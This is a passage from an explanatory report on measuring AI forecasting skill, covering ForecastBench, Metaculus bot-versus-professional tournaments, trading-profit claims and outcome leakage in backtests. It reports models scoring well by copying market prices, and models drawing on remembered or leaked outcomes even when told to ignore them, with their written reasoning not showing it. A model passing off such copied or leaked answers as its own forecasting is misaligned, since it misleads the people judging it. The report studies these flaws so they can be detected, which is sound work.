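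Good Judgment also cites evidence from outside ForecastBench, including a *Financial Times* test on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. An AI system did about as well as the market, and Good Judgment says that superforecasters have consistently done better. In September 2025, for instance, they gave a rate cut a 100% chance while the market's estimate was in the low 90s. The Federal Reserve meets eight times a year, so the test covers about 14 decisions, and moving from 92% to 100% on an event that happens improves a Brier score by only 0.0064. Good Judgment also points out that Metaculus's professional forecasters had led bots in its contests "by a large margin", but Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the difference was no longer statistically significant by summer 2026.

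### How much forecasters add to the market price

The Institute called the market questions the better test of human-like skill because they often require judgment about unusual events. But the entrants see the market price, and many language models have copied it. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts and gave the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. Copying is a sensible way to get a good score, since prices are usually accurate, but a score earned this way is almost no evidence of whether a model can forecast.

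Dominus calculated the score an entrant would earn by copying market prices. A market question's difficulty is the market's own Brier score, so always submitting the price from the due date would give an adjusted score equal to the average difficulty. In August 2026 that was 0.0769, a Brier Index of 72.26. Entrants see a price that is ten days older and slightly less accurate. On 3,175 questions with both prices available, the older price had a Brier score of 0.0843 and the newer one 0.0767. Adding the difference to the average difficulty gives an adjusted score of 0.0845 for copying the older price, an index of 70.93.

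| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cassi's leading system | 76.6 |
| Superforecaster median | 75.6 |
| Copying the price from the due date | 72.26 |
| Copying the price shown to entrants | 70.93 |
| The Institute's own model runs, with the price shown (median) | 68.1 |
| The Institute's own model runs, without the price (median) | 51.5 |
| Always saying 50% | 50 |

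The last rows come from an experiment built into the benchmark, in which the Institute runs the same models on the same questions with and without the price. Seeing the price improved the index in 29 of 30 runs, by a median of about 16 points. Even with the price, these models did worse than if they had copied it, and without it they did little better than always forecasting 50%. Of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard, 204 scored at or below 70.93.

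Dominus also compared each of the 527 entries that had at least 50 resolved market questions with the market price, testing for statistical significance. Because this involved many tests, Dominus applied a correction that limits false positives to about 5% of the results declared significant. After the correction, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market price, and none was significantly better.

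Dominus describes this as a comparison with the price that entrants were shown, but the test uses the adjusted scores, which compare forecasters with the newer price from the due date. An entrant who copied the older price on every question would trail the newer one by about 0.0076, which could count as significantly worse over thousands of questions. Some of the 442 may therefore have matched or beaten the price they saw. The newer price is still a fair standard for systems that can look up live prices, which is why the Institute uses it on the tournament leaderboard.

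Cassi's system and the superforecaster median come closest to beating the market. Without the correction, their p-values are 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus argues that it is fair to read these two p-values uncorrected, because the Institute and Good Judgment had singled out Cassi and the superforecasters before the analysis. That is a good argument for the superforecasters, who qualified through tournaments held years earlier, but a weaker one for Cassi, which the Institute singled out because it was at the top of the leaderboard. The questions that put Cassi there in July still count toward its August score, so some of its edge is probably luck that helped it reach the top.

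Neither Cassi's system nor the superforecasters forecast independently of the market. Cassi's system compares its forecast with the market price and, if they differ a lot, lets a language model revise the forecast. Bastani and colleagues report that this step improved an earlier version's Brier score by nearly 0.01. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and one wrote that the current price of 36% seemed "about right". The market half of ForecastBench therefore measures how much a forecaster can improve on a market price. This is useful to someone who already has a price, but it is a poor guide to how well the same system would do on a question with no market.

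Dominus checked whether the superforecasters' 57 questions happened to suit them. The average forecaster does best relative to the market when the price is near 50%, so a set with many uncertain questions could make anyone who answered it look better. Reweighting the questions to match the mix of prices that AI systems faced changed the superforecasters' edge only from 0.0173 to 0.0179. The mix of prices therefore does not explain their result, although 57 questions are still very few.

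Comparing the published index across dates can be misleading. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, though their forecasts and their edge over the market had not changed. The index fell because later questions were harder for the market, which raised the average difficulty that the formula adds back by 37%. Ratios between scores also change with average difficulty. In April, Good Judgment wrote that the best AI system's Brier score on market questions was about 50% larger than the superforecasters', at 0.059 against 0.039. With August's average difficulty, the same forecasts would score about 0.079 and 0.060, a difference of 33%. The edge over the market does not change with average difficulty, so it is the better number to quote.

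### The next human baseline

The Institute announced a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026, but no results had appeared by early December. If the superforecasters and the current systems answer the same questions, researchers will be able to compare them directly, without a chain of older models and with less noise.

Good Judgment expects a repeat of the 2024 design to have the same flaws. It would prefer an ongoing competition in which forecasters can update their forecasts, with questions that decision-makers have nominated. That would better test how superforecasters work in practice, though Good Judgment would also be a competitor.

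Whatever the design, some results will arrive much sooner than others. The one-week and one-month forecasts of data series will resolve almost immediately, but market questions take much longer. More than a third of the market questions in the 2024 survey were still unresolved two years later.

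## Tournaments between professional forecasters and bots

ForecastBench compares current AI systems with answers that superforecasters gave in 2024. Metaculus runs a more direct contest, in which people and AI systems forecast the same new questions at about the same time. The series began in the third quarter of 2024 as the AI Benchmarking Series and is now called FutureEval. The bots are programs that collect news, give the question to one or more language models and submit a forecast without human help. Companies, students and hobbyists build them, and in spring 2026 they competed for $50,000.

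### How a season works

Between January 7 and April 15, 2026, Metaculus released a new question every two hours and gave the bots 90 minutes to answer it. The questions included how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by mid-March. 173 bots competed on 297 scored questions.

Metaculus gave about a third of the same questions, picked at random, to ten Pro Forecasters, whom it selects for their accuracy on the site and their clear explanations. The Pros had three days for each question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots answered during the last 90 minutes, so both sides had similarly recent news. Neither side could see the other's forecasts.

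This secrecy matters because an entrant can do well on ForecastBench's market questions by copying the market price. Bots in FutureEval can still use human crowd forecasts where a similar question exists elsewhere. In a mid-2025 Metaculus survey of 19 prize-winning developers, seven said their bots checked similar Metaculus questions or prediction markets.

The main comparison is between a team of bots and the team of Pros. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. The head-to-head score is

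100 × ln(b / p),

where b and p are the probabilities that the bot team and the Pro team gave to what actually happened. A negative score means that the Pros did better. For a sense of scale, Metaculus imagines a series of coin-flip events. Someone who says 30% or 70% at random will average about −9 against a forecaster who always says 50%. To average −20, they would have to say about 21% or 79%.

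### Choosing the bot team on separate questions

Metaculus picks the ten bots by their total peer scores on the questions that the Pros did not answer, of which 198 counted in spring 2026. Metaculus compares this to a qualification tournament and explains that choosing the best bots on the shared questions would mean picking the team after seeing the results.

The bias could be large. A leading bot's average score over the 99 shared questions had a standard error of roughly 3.5 points. If all 173 bots were equally good and their luck were independent, the ten top scorers would be about two standard errors above the average, so luck would account for around seven points of each one's score. The same luck would also count in the match against the Pros. Real bots differ in skill and share much of their luck, so the true bias would be smaller. But the Pros won by only 1.25 points that season,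 and a bias of two points would have reversed the result.

The team would also have been different, since four of the ten bots that qualified (CumulativeBot, pgodzinai, laertes and nostreambot) were not among the ten best bots on the shared questions. The other six were, whereas random rankings would have an overlap of less than one on average. This consistency suggests that the ranking reflects more than luck, though part of it may come from ranking by total points, which favors bots that answer every question.

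The summer 2026 results are stronger evidence. The ten bots chosen for their performance on the separate questions scored −0.26 against the Pros, while Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. If that performance had been mostly luck, the ten would not have had such an advantage.

### Six seasons of results

| Season | Bots on the team | Head-to-head score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
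| July–September 2024 | 9 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | 1 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| January–March 2025 | 10 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | 10 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | 10 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | 10 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The last interval is an estimate calculated from Wilson's p-value of 0.935. In the early seasons, Metaculus used the data to choose how many bots to include in the team, and in late 2024 the bot pgodzinai did better alone than in any larger team.

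The 93 shared questions in mid-2025 were enough to show that the Pros were ahead. The interval for that season implies that the score on a single question had a standard deviation of about 42 points. With that much variation, a test on 93 questions has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 12 points, so a gap of 20 was easy to detect.

By spring 2026 the standard deviation had fallen to about 18, probably because the two teams' forecasts had moved closer together. The 99 questions were then enough to reliably detect a gap of about five points, but a one-point gap would require about 2,600. Metaculus' *FutureEval* starts a new season every four months, so collecting that many at 100 shared questions per season would take nearly nine years, and the bots would have changed long before then.

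A single lucky forecast can change a bot's average score by as much as the spring gap. In December 2024 the Pros gave a 72% chance that Nvidia would end the year as the world's most valuable company. The bot Pgodzinai gave 3%, partly because it put the company's value at $1.2 trillion instead of $3.6 trillion. Nvidia did not finish first, and the bot earned 124 points on that question, which adds about 1.3 points to an average over 96 questions.

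Wilson (2026), in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, avoids calling the spring result a tie. Combining spring and summer, with more weight on the less noisy season, puts the Pros ahead by about one point, with an interval from four points ahead to two points behind. A four-point gap would not be trivial, since a forecaster would have to be 14 percentage points off on every coin-flip event to trail a perfect forecaster by that much. The results fit both the parity that the Forecasting Research Institute reported on ForecastBench and a modest lead for the Pros.

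The average also hides how often each team won in the spring. The Pros had the better score on 64% of the questions, and if each team were equally likely to win a question, a split at least that uneven would happen only about 1% of the time. But the bots' wins were often bigger, and a forecaster can win more often while forecasting worse. If an event has a 90% chance, someone who says 95% will beat someone who says 90% nine times out of ten. She gains about five points on the other forecaster when the event happens and loses 69 when it doesn't, so she scores about two points worse on average. The average score is therefore a better guide to forecasting ability than the share of questions won, even though it is noisier.

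### Whether the bots were improving

Metaculus announced in its late-2024 analysis that bots were closing the gap, citing a rise in their score from −11.3 to −8.9 and the fact that the Pros' lead was no longer statistically significant. Readers objected that a test with a single question would also have failed to find a significant difference, and Metaculus conceded that the analysis's title was a bit dramatic. The bots' scores fell to −17.7 and −20.03 in the next two seasons.

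Those two seasons did not show that the bots were getting worse, either. All four early intervals include −15. Combining the four seasons gives an average of almost exactly −15, and if that had been the true score throughout, differences as large as the observed ones would arise about 30% of the time. The spring 2026 score was about four standard errors better than the previous season's, which is too large an improvement to be luck.

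Metaculus also changed the mix of questions, adding multiple-choice and numeric ones in early 2025 after using only yes-or-no questions in the 2024 seasons. The bot team scored −37.5 on multiple-choice questions that season, against −9.8 on yes-or-no questions. Metaculus also suspects that the Pros improved as they got used to working together. The Pros it asked said that learning from one another had helped them more than AI tools.

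The bots may well have been improving during this period without gaining on the Pros. As a control, Metaculus entered the same simple bot, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, in all four early seasons. It finished 4th of 55, 17th of 44, 44th of 45 and 82nd of 96. The obvious explanation is that its competitors got better, although GPT-4o's increasingly outdated knowledge probably contributed, and Metaculus made small changes to the bot's prompt and news source.

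By spring 2026 the bot team trailed the professionals by only 2.51 points on yes-or-no questions and 5.02 on multiple choice, and it led by 3.47 on numeric questions. These samples are small, and the format of some numeric questions favors bots. Bots submit forecasts through software, so when the answer must be a whole number, they can put all their probability on whole numbers, while people have to draw a curve on a screen. Metaculus changes the format of such questions when it discovers the problem, since the advantage has nothing to do with forecasting skill.

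### Whether individual ranks repeat

All ten professional forecasters finished above every bot in both early seasons of 2025. In spring 2026 professionals took nine of the top ten places, and in summer they took six, including the top four.

The Pros' places are not independent, because the Pros could read one another's forecasts and the bots could not. A good argument from one Pro may have raised the scores of all ten. The team comparison is fairer, since both sides then benefit from pooling. The individual results still matter to anyone deciding whether to consult one bot or one Pro who belongs to a good group.

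Much of the ranking among the ten Pros in spring 2026 could be chance. Their average scores ranged from 18.6 to 25.3, with a standard deviation of 1.9, while each average had a standard error of about 3.5, though some of that error is luck that all ten shared. Metaculus publishes the Pros' results anonymously, with letters assigned by rank, so its leaderboards do not show whether the same people lead each season.

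Tracking bots by name across seasons gives a rough check on whether the rankings are random. Metaculus' rankings on the separate questions put pgodzinai, built by the software engineer Phil Godzin, and manticAI, built by a forecasting startup, in the top ten in late 2024, in both early seasons of 2025 and in spring 2026. If the rankings were random, the expected number of bots in the top ten in all four seasons would be about 0.01.

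The top tens as a whole follow a similar pattern. At least four of the late-2024 top ten placed there again the next season, compared with about two expected by chance. Three of the early-2025 top ten repeated in mid-2025, and three of the mid-2025 top ten repeated in spring 2026, compared with one or fewer expected by chance each time. GreeneiBot2 missed the mid-2025 top ten but won in spring 2026. Metaculus congratulated two other early leaders, MWG and histerio, on finishing second and third in the first season and second and fifth in the next, but neither made the top ten in early 2025.

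These overlaps cover only the leaders and are not season-to-season correlations like the 0.65 for the Good Judgment Project's volunteers. They suggest lasting differences, more between developers than between bots. Developers can replace a bot's language model during a season. ManticAI was using OpenAI's o3-mini in early 2025 and planned to switch to its own models, while the GPT-4o control bot, which kept its model, fell in the rankings. Someone who chooses a bot by its past rank is relying on its developer to keep updating it.

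Developers' contribution to their bots' performance has also grown. Metaculus's own bots give each model the same simple prompt. The best of them finished first in early 2025, second in mid-2025 and 18th in spring 2026. Metaculus estimates that the five best elaborate bots in the fall 2025 tournament, which had no match against the Pros, beat a simple bot using the same model by 5 to 11 points per question.

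Over three seasons, Metaculus compared bots that differed only in their search provider, and the best provider changed from season to season. A company that chose its provider from the first season's ranking would probably have been relying on noise.

Some of the same bots do well in the Metaculus Cup, where they compete with ordinary users. Laertes, cassi and manticAI were among the top five in August 2026, and de Neufville counted five bots in the top ten. He calls such placings "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head tests, although he works with Preseen, a company whose bot came third in the spring Cup. Rank in the Cup depends heavily on how many questions an entrant answers. One of Metaculus's simple bots finished 23rd of 539 in fall 2025, but it also ranked 23rd among the 42 entrants who answered more than three quarters of the questions, slightly below the middle of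 that group.

### Trading profit as a measure of skill

Prediction markets offer a different test. A contract pays $1 if an event happens, so its price is roughly the probability the market gives that event. A trader whose forecasts are better than the price should make money over time, while copying the price earns nothing.

Under ideal conditions, profit is a log score. Suppose a trader believes an event has probability p, the price is c, and p is higher than c. The Kelly criterion, a rule for making money grow as fast as possible in the long run, has her bet the fraction (p − c)/(1 − c) of her money. The bet then multiplies her money by

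p/c if the event happens, and
(1 − p)/(1 − c) if it does not.

Her head-to-head score against the market is 100 times the logarithm of that multiple. Two traders who follow the rule on the same contracts at the same prices will therefore rank in the same order by profit as by log score.

Real traders choose their own bet sizes, which can affect their returns more than their forecasts do. Suppose two traders make the same correct forecast, that an event priced at 50% has a 60% chance, and both find 100 such bets in a row. One follows the rule and bets 20% of her money each time, which typically turns $1,000 into about $7,500. The other also starts with $1,000 but bets half of his money each time, and typically ends with about $33.

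Trading profits also depend on timing. A trader can buy at 40 cents, sell at 60 cents after a rumor raises the price, and make a 50% profit on an event that never happens. That trader predicted how other traders would behave, or reacted to news faster than they did. A small market also limits how much a trader can earn from a good forecast, so someone with a large edge in a quiet market can earn less than someone with a tiny edge in a busy one.

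In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) writes that a startup founder told him his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a US prediction market. Another founder reported beating the stock market by 25% with a portfolio designed not to depend on the market's overall direction, and said his company had beaten prediction markets by similar margins. Alexander says the second result could be luck, but he believes the founders, partly because forecasters had expected AI to overtake people in 2026 or 2027 based on the trend in benchmark scores.

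A multiple of 57,000 corresponds to about 1,095 points of head-to-head score. A trader who followed the Kelly rule, with an average edge of ten points over the price, would need about 110 successive bets to reach that multiple. A trader with a smaller edge could also reach it by betting more aggressively and having some luck, so we can't tell from the profit how good the forecasts were.

Luck alone can also produce such a result if enough people try. At fair prices, no betting strategy changes the expected value of a trader's money, so the chance of turning $35 into $2 million is at most 1 in 57,000. If a million traders tried, about 17 could succeed without any skill. Luck alone is not the most likely explanation for the founder's story, because most traders never gamble that hard and there are far fewer AI forecasting companies than traders. But the number of people who tried is unknown,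 and those whose AI lost its $35 had little reason to tell Alexander.

The stock market result is easier to explain by luck. If the yearly returns of such a portfolio typically vary by 20 percentage points, a manager with no skill will beat the market by 25 points about one year in ten.

FutureEval lists every entrant, including those who did badly, and has tournament records for both companies. Preseen, which Alexander identifies as the company with the Kalshi winnings, entered two bots in spring 2026 that finished second and fifth of 173. FutureSearch, the company with the stock market claim, had an average score high enough for the top five, but its bot answered only 51 of the 297 questions and finished 41st on total points. Preseen's placings are better evidence of forecasting skill than its $2 million in winnings, because anyone can see how many bots competed and how the others did.

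## Testing models on questions whose answers are already known

A FutureEval season takes months. A developer who needs results sooner can run a backtest, in which a model forecasts past events as if they had not happened yet and is scored immediately. Many resolved questions are available, and every model can answer the same ones. In *OracleProto*, Ma, Ruan and colleagues (2026) collected 24,300 predictions from 27 model configurations on 300 resolved questions.

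A backtest measures forecasting ability only if the model has no information from after the simulated forecast date. Information about the outcome can leak to the model through its training data, its web searches or the questions themselves.

### Outcomes in the training data

Developers publish a knowledge cutoff, the date when a model's training data ends, and researchers usually test on events after it. The date is only approximate. Paleka and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 for the date of President Biden's meeting with Xi Jinping that year, and it did not identify one. When they told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, November 15. The answer may have been a guess, because newspapers were already discussing a November meeting in October. Data that developers collect after the main training run, such as users' ratings of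 answers, can also contain later news.

Some researchers test on older events and instruct the model to ignore what it knows about them. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with nine models and 477 Metaculus questions, 201 of which had resolved before every model's knowledge cutoff and 276 after. The models did much better on the older questions, and telling them to use only knowledge from before 2023 removed just 48% of the gap.

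The older questions were about as hard as the newer ones. The Metaculus crowd's early forecasts had a Brier score of 0.232 on the older questions and 0.243 on the newer ones, while the models averaged about 0.11 and 0.24. Testing only on the older questions would have made the models look far better than the crowd, though they were about level with it on questions they could not have read about.

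Reading a model's reasoning does not reliably reveal the problem. Models trained to reason at length almost never mentioned later events in their explanations, yet their gap between older and newer questions was larger than the other models' (0.086 against 0.064).

### Searches that return later pages

Forecasting systems usually search the web, so a backtest has to hide everything published after the forecast date. Many researchers rely on the search engine's date filter to do this. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026), El Lahib, Xia and colleagues tested these filters on 393 resolved Metaculus questions. They ran 10 to 20 searches per question on Google and DuckDuckGo, with the filter set to the period before the question opened, and a language model rated how much each page revealed about the outcome. On Google, searches for 71% of the questions returned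 at least one page with strong evidence about the outcome, and searches for 41% returned a page that stated the answer. The figures for DuckDuckGo were 81% and 55%. The model's ratings matched human ratings on 76% of a sample of 134 pages, and most disagreements were between neighboring ratings.

Pages got through in several ways:

- A database of missile tests, first published in 2017, passed a 2021 filter although its owners had added launches up to 2023.
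- A 2016 article on North Korea had nothing recent in its text, but a box of related articles beside it mentioned a missile launch in December 2023.
- A page on NATO gave 2020 as the date of its last update and also said that Finland had joined in 2023.
- A timeline of relations between the US and Iran up to 2025 listed no war, which answered a question about whether there would be one by 2024.

To measure how leaked answers affect scores, El Lahib and colleagues had a model forecast 93 questions from 2025, after its knowledge cutoff. The model scored 0.244 with no pages, 0.242 with only leak-free pages, and 0.108 with only pages that stated or strongly implied the answer.

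These 93 questions were chosen because each had at least one page that stated the answer, so the average improvement across a whole backtest would be smaller. If 41% of the backtest's questions improved by this much and the rest did not improve, the average Brier score would fall by about 0.056. That drop is still more than twice superforecasters' lead over the best model on ForecastBench in 2024.

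Leakage was worse for older questions, which have had more time to accumulate updates. About 46% of Google's pages contained later information for 2021 cutoffs, compared with 27% for 2025 cutoffs. But leakage also affects recent questions. In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) recorded what search services returned for prediction-market questions in September 2026, while the questions were still open. After the outcomes were known, they repeated the searches with date filters on for 60 of the questions, and had Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash forecast from both sets of results.

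| Search results given to the model | Questions whose outcome the results all but gave away | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded before the outcome (Tavily) | 10% | 0.224 |
| Searched afterwards with a date filter (Serper) | 43% | 0.194 |
| Searched afterwards with a date filter (Tavily) | 60% | 0.137 |
| Searched afterwards with a date filter (Exa) | 92% | 0.080 |

The 10% for the recorded results consists mostly of facts that were already public and mistakes by the model that checked for leaks. Exa's filter removed every page it dated too late, but it let through undated pages, which made up 61% of its results. With those pages, Gemini's score was less than half the 0.176 that market prices averaged on the full set of questions, and a backtest that beats the market by that much has probably leaked.

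Even with a perfect date filter, search results can reveal later events, because today's search engine ranks the old pages. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018, the results featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the COVID-19 pandemic.

### Questions that give away their own answers

Suppose a researcher in 2025 tests a model on a question from 2021, "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?" She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could have resolved by 2025 only if she had died. A model that knows it is taking a backtest in 2025 can therefore infer that the answer is no without knowing anything about her health.

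Paleka and colleagues looked for such giveaways in four published question sets, including one that some of them had built. In the set behind a 2024 forecasting system by Danny Halawi and colleagues, at least 3.8% of the questions, such as whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036, had resolved before their deadlines, which gave away the answer. In another set, the share was at least 10%. Even 3.8% matters, because answering that many questions perfectly, when an honest forecast would have been 50%, improves an average Brier score by about 0.01.

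Questions written from news articles have a different flaw, because newspapers report what happened and rarely what didn't. One set included a question about whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would ask this beforehand, so the detail suggests that the answer is yes. Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on questions from this set, then had it answer later questions without any news. It got over 80% of these yes-or-no questions right, compared with 50% for guessing. With the same method, accuracy was 55% on Metaculus questions and 59% on Manifold questions.

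One remedy is to write near-copies of such questions that resolve the other way, but Paleka and colleagues found that this still produced questions too specific for anyone to have asked in advance. They recommend keeping a question only if every possible answer could already have been confirmed. This excludes most questions with distant deadlines, including many of the most interesting ones about AI. They acknowledge they have no proof that these flaws improved any published result, and claim only that the results are hard to trust.

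### Blocking leaks

The safest protection against leaks from training data is to use only questions that resolved after the model's release. Paleka and colleagues point out that this leaves fewer and fewer questions, since developers release models more often and with more recent training data. The remaining questions also have short horizons. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) checks the date of each claim as a model writes it and lets the model use only verified claims. But Li and colleagues' results suggest that a forecast can reflect a known outcome even when the written reasoning contains no trace of it.

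The strictest protection for searches is to limit them to an archive of pages saved before the forecast date. *FutureSim* (2026) uses an archive of 7.36 million news articles because its developers found faults in search services' date filters. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) builds an archive of 20.1 million news pages and ranks them using only text from before the forecast date, which avoids the "wuhan" problem. However, a model can find only what the archive contains.

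Wang and colleagues therefore add live web pages after a language model has screened them for later information. The model withheld 16% of 302,561 pages, including any whose timing was unclear. The researchers screened 3,087 pages again with more computing effort and found only 14 that revealed later events but had passed the first screening.

Ma and colleagues screened search results more aggressively and kept only about 42% of them, which probably removed legitimate evidence too. Of 10,000 results that survived, 1.37% still contained later facts. The defenses in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* left a similar share, 1.5%. A model reads several results per question, so the share of questions affected is higher. If it reads eight and leaks are spread evenly, it will see at least one leak on about 10% of questions, although most leaks don't reveal the answer.

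A screener that removes pages revealing the answer to a question should not be given that answer. Chai, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave their screener the answer in *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting*. In one case it withheld a forecast of award nominations because the forecast was correct, even though it was published two days before the announcement and a real forecaster could have read it. Removing accurate predictions while keeping inaccurate ones biases the evidence against the true outcome.

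Tao and colleagues save search results while the questions are still open, so they don't have to screen them for later facts. Collecting the results for 150 questions over two weeks cost about $130. Once the outcomes are known, the researchers can immediately test any model on the same evidence, as long as its training data ends before the questions resolved. All of these question sets eventually become unusable for new models, whereas live benchmarks such as ForecastBench keep adding questions.

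### Adjusting scores for leakage

If some leakage is unavoidable, researchers could estimate how much it improved a model's score and subtract that amount. The usual check compares the model's scores on questions from before and after its knowledge cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this check fails because scores can differ between periods even when the model cannot have seen the answers. They scored five leading models on ForecastBench questions that had resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff. Four did noticeably better on the earlier questions than on the later ones, by up to 0.061 in Brier score relative to the crowd. This is because models know more about the period just before their cutoff, which legitimately helps them forecast events soon after it.

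Zhang and Stadie prove that forecasts and outcomes alone can't separate this effect from leakage, however many questions there are. A skilled model with no leakage can get exactly the same scores as a weaker model with a lot of leakage.

They also model how much a partial memory of the outcome helps. Let h be the forecast the model would make honestly, Y the outcome (1 or 0), and w the strength of the memory, from 0 to 1. The model's forecast is then

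(1 − w)h + wY.

Suppose a model partly remembers how a question resolved, and its forecast is a weighted average of the outcome Y (1 if the event happens, 0 if not) and the honest forecast h it would have made without that memory, with weight w on the outcome. The memory multiplies the forecast's distance from the outcome by 1 − w, so the Brier score on the question falls from (h − Y)² to (1 − w)²(h − Y)². If the honest forecast is 30%, the event happens and w is 0.5, the model's forecast is 65% and its Brier score falls from 0.49 to about 0.12, which is three quarters of the improvement that full recall would give. Leakage helps most on surprising outcomes, where an honest forecast would have scored badly.

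Researchers trained two copies of a model on the same 95 million tokens (word fragments) of text, except that one copy's text included documents stating the outcomes of forecasting questions, and the other's had those outcomes removed. Including one such document per question improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and including 64 improved it by 0.063. With 64 documents, the gain was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth.

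Zhang and Stadie propose two ways to estimate how much a real model gains from leakage. The first is to look for a sudden worsening in its score at the cutoff, since memorized outcomes stop there while legitimate knowledge fades gradually. The second is to compare it with another model that cannot have seen any of the answers. Suppose the audited model's Brier score worsens from 0.15 before its cutoff to 0.21 after it, while the other model's worsens from 0.18 to 0.20 on the same questions. The audited model's score worsens by 0.04 more, so the estimated leakage is 0.04 and the adjusted score for the earlier questions is 0.19.

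This comparison works only if the two models' legitimate knowledge fades at the same rate. Zhang and Stadie found no significant leakage in one model when they compared it with a well-matched model, but their estimate rose to 0.055 when they used the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo instead.

Tests for sudden worsening at the cutoffs of four leading models found no significant case, but they could reliably detect only effects of 0.05 to 0.11. A separate comparison with forecasts that related models had made before the outcomes were known found a jump of 0.078 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124), but it used only 60 questions from before the cutoff. A jump is also a poor estimate of the correction a score needs. In the experiment with two copies, the jump was about twice the true average gain, because learning outcomes that were mostly "no" also made the model worse on later questions.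 These methods can expose heavy contamination, but they are too imprecise to adjust scores when leading systems differ by 0.02 or less.

### Whether leakage changes rankings

A developer choosing between models may not care if every score is inflated, as long as the best model still ranks first. Paleka and colleagues accept that some flaws may not affect comparisons between models, but they warn that models may differ in how much they exploit those flaws. Chai and colleagues provide the best evidence that rankings survive. They tested five models on 61 old questions, first with unrestricted web access and then with leaks filtered out, and scored them from 0 to 100, with higher scores being better.

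| Model | Unrestricted web | Leaks filtered out |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 69.1 | 35.0 |
| GLM-5 | 67.5 | 30.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.4 | 33.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 60.6 | 27.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 47.8 | 22.8 |

Every score fell by at least 25 points, but only GLM-5 and GPT-5.4 swapped ranks. Chai and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.92 between filtered scores and scores on a live benchmark. The correlation comes from 11 runs of five systems, four of which were built on GPT-5.4, so it is weak evidence that the method would rank a wide range of models correctly.

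Ma and colleagues found less stable rankings. They gave four models the same 300 questions, once with a date filter alone and once with their full screening. Scores were 12.7 to 16.4 points higher with the date filter alone, a larger difference than the 11 points separating the best and worst of all 27 configurations. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash ranked second of the four with full screening and last with the date filter alone, though the four models were within 1.5 points of each other with the date filter, so their order there could be chance. Anyone comparing models across papers could easily mistake a difference in screening for a difference in skill.

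Leaks from training data can distort rankings more because they depend on each model's cutoff. Li and colleagues compared GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 on questions from late 2024, after GPT-5.1's cutoff but before DeepSeek's. DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, where lower is better. On questions that neither could have seen, GPT-5.1 was slightly ahead, at 0.21 against 0.23. DeepSeek's advantage in late 2024 may come partly from legitimate knowledge of more recent events, but a ranking based on those questions would still have favored the wrong model.

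Large gaps between models therefore probably remain even when searches leak answers, if all the models use the same search tool and have similar cutoffs. Small gaps may be unreliable even without leaks. Tao and colleagues had four models forecast using leak-free search results from Tavily and then from Exa, and the two rankings had a correlation of zero.

### Problems that remain without leakage

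A clean backtest can still use the wrong questions. Sports made up over 90% of the candidate questions that Tao and colleagues found on Polymarket and Kalshi. They set quotas to broaden the mix, but 109 of the 150 questions were still about sports or culture. On ordinary bets about match results, the models' Brier scores were within 0.004 of the market's. Almost all of the models' deficit came from questions outside sports, including culture questions such as album sales. With the markets' own mix of questions, the models would have looked nearly as good as the market.

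A single event can also decide many questions, as in Paleka and colleagues' example of the 2024 presidential election. They illustrate the problem with a simple model in which a hidden coin flip determines whether every event in a set has a two-thirds or a one-third chance of happening. A forecaster who doesn't know the result of the flip should say 50% each time, which gives her a Brier score of 0.25. One who always says two thirds will average 0.222 if the events have a two-thirds chance and 0.333 if they have a one-third chance. He is the worse forecaster, but he scores better than she does half the time, and adding questions from the same set does not help identify who is better.

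Their remedy is to repeat the test from several forecast dates. If each of ten sets had its own hidden coin, he would need at least eight to land in his favor, which has a chance of about 5%. By this standard, Wang and colleagues' first set is vulnerable, since all 287 questions ask for forecasts as of July 1, 2026. Their software can produce sets for other dates, and they have already run it for March.

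Developers can also spoil a clean backtest by using it to improve their systems. If they try many versions and keep the top scorer, they select partly for luck. Training a model directly on past questions also teaches it what happened, as well as how to forecast. For example, a model trained on the result of an election can infer a good deal about who won the primaries. Paleka and colleagues note that training on events in date order avoids this problem, but teaches the model to forecast only the next event, not events years away.

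## How well people and models have forecast AI developments

To find out who forecasts AI developments well, researchers need recorded forecasts whose outcomes are now known. Only a few contests and surveys provide them, and most of the forecasters are people.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

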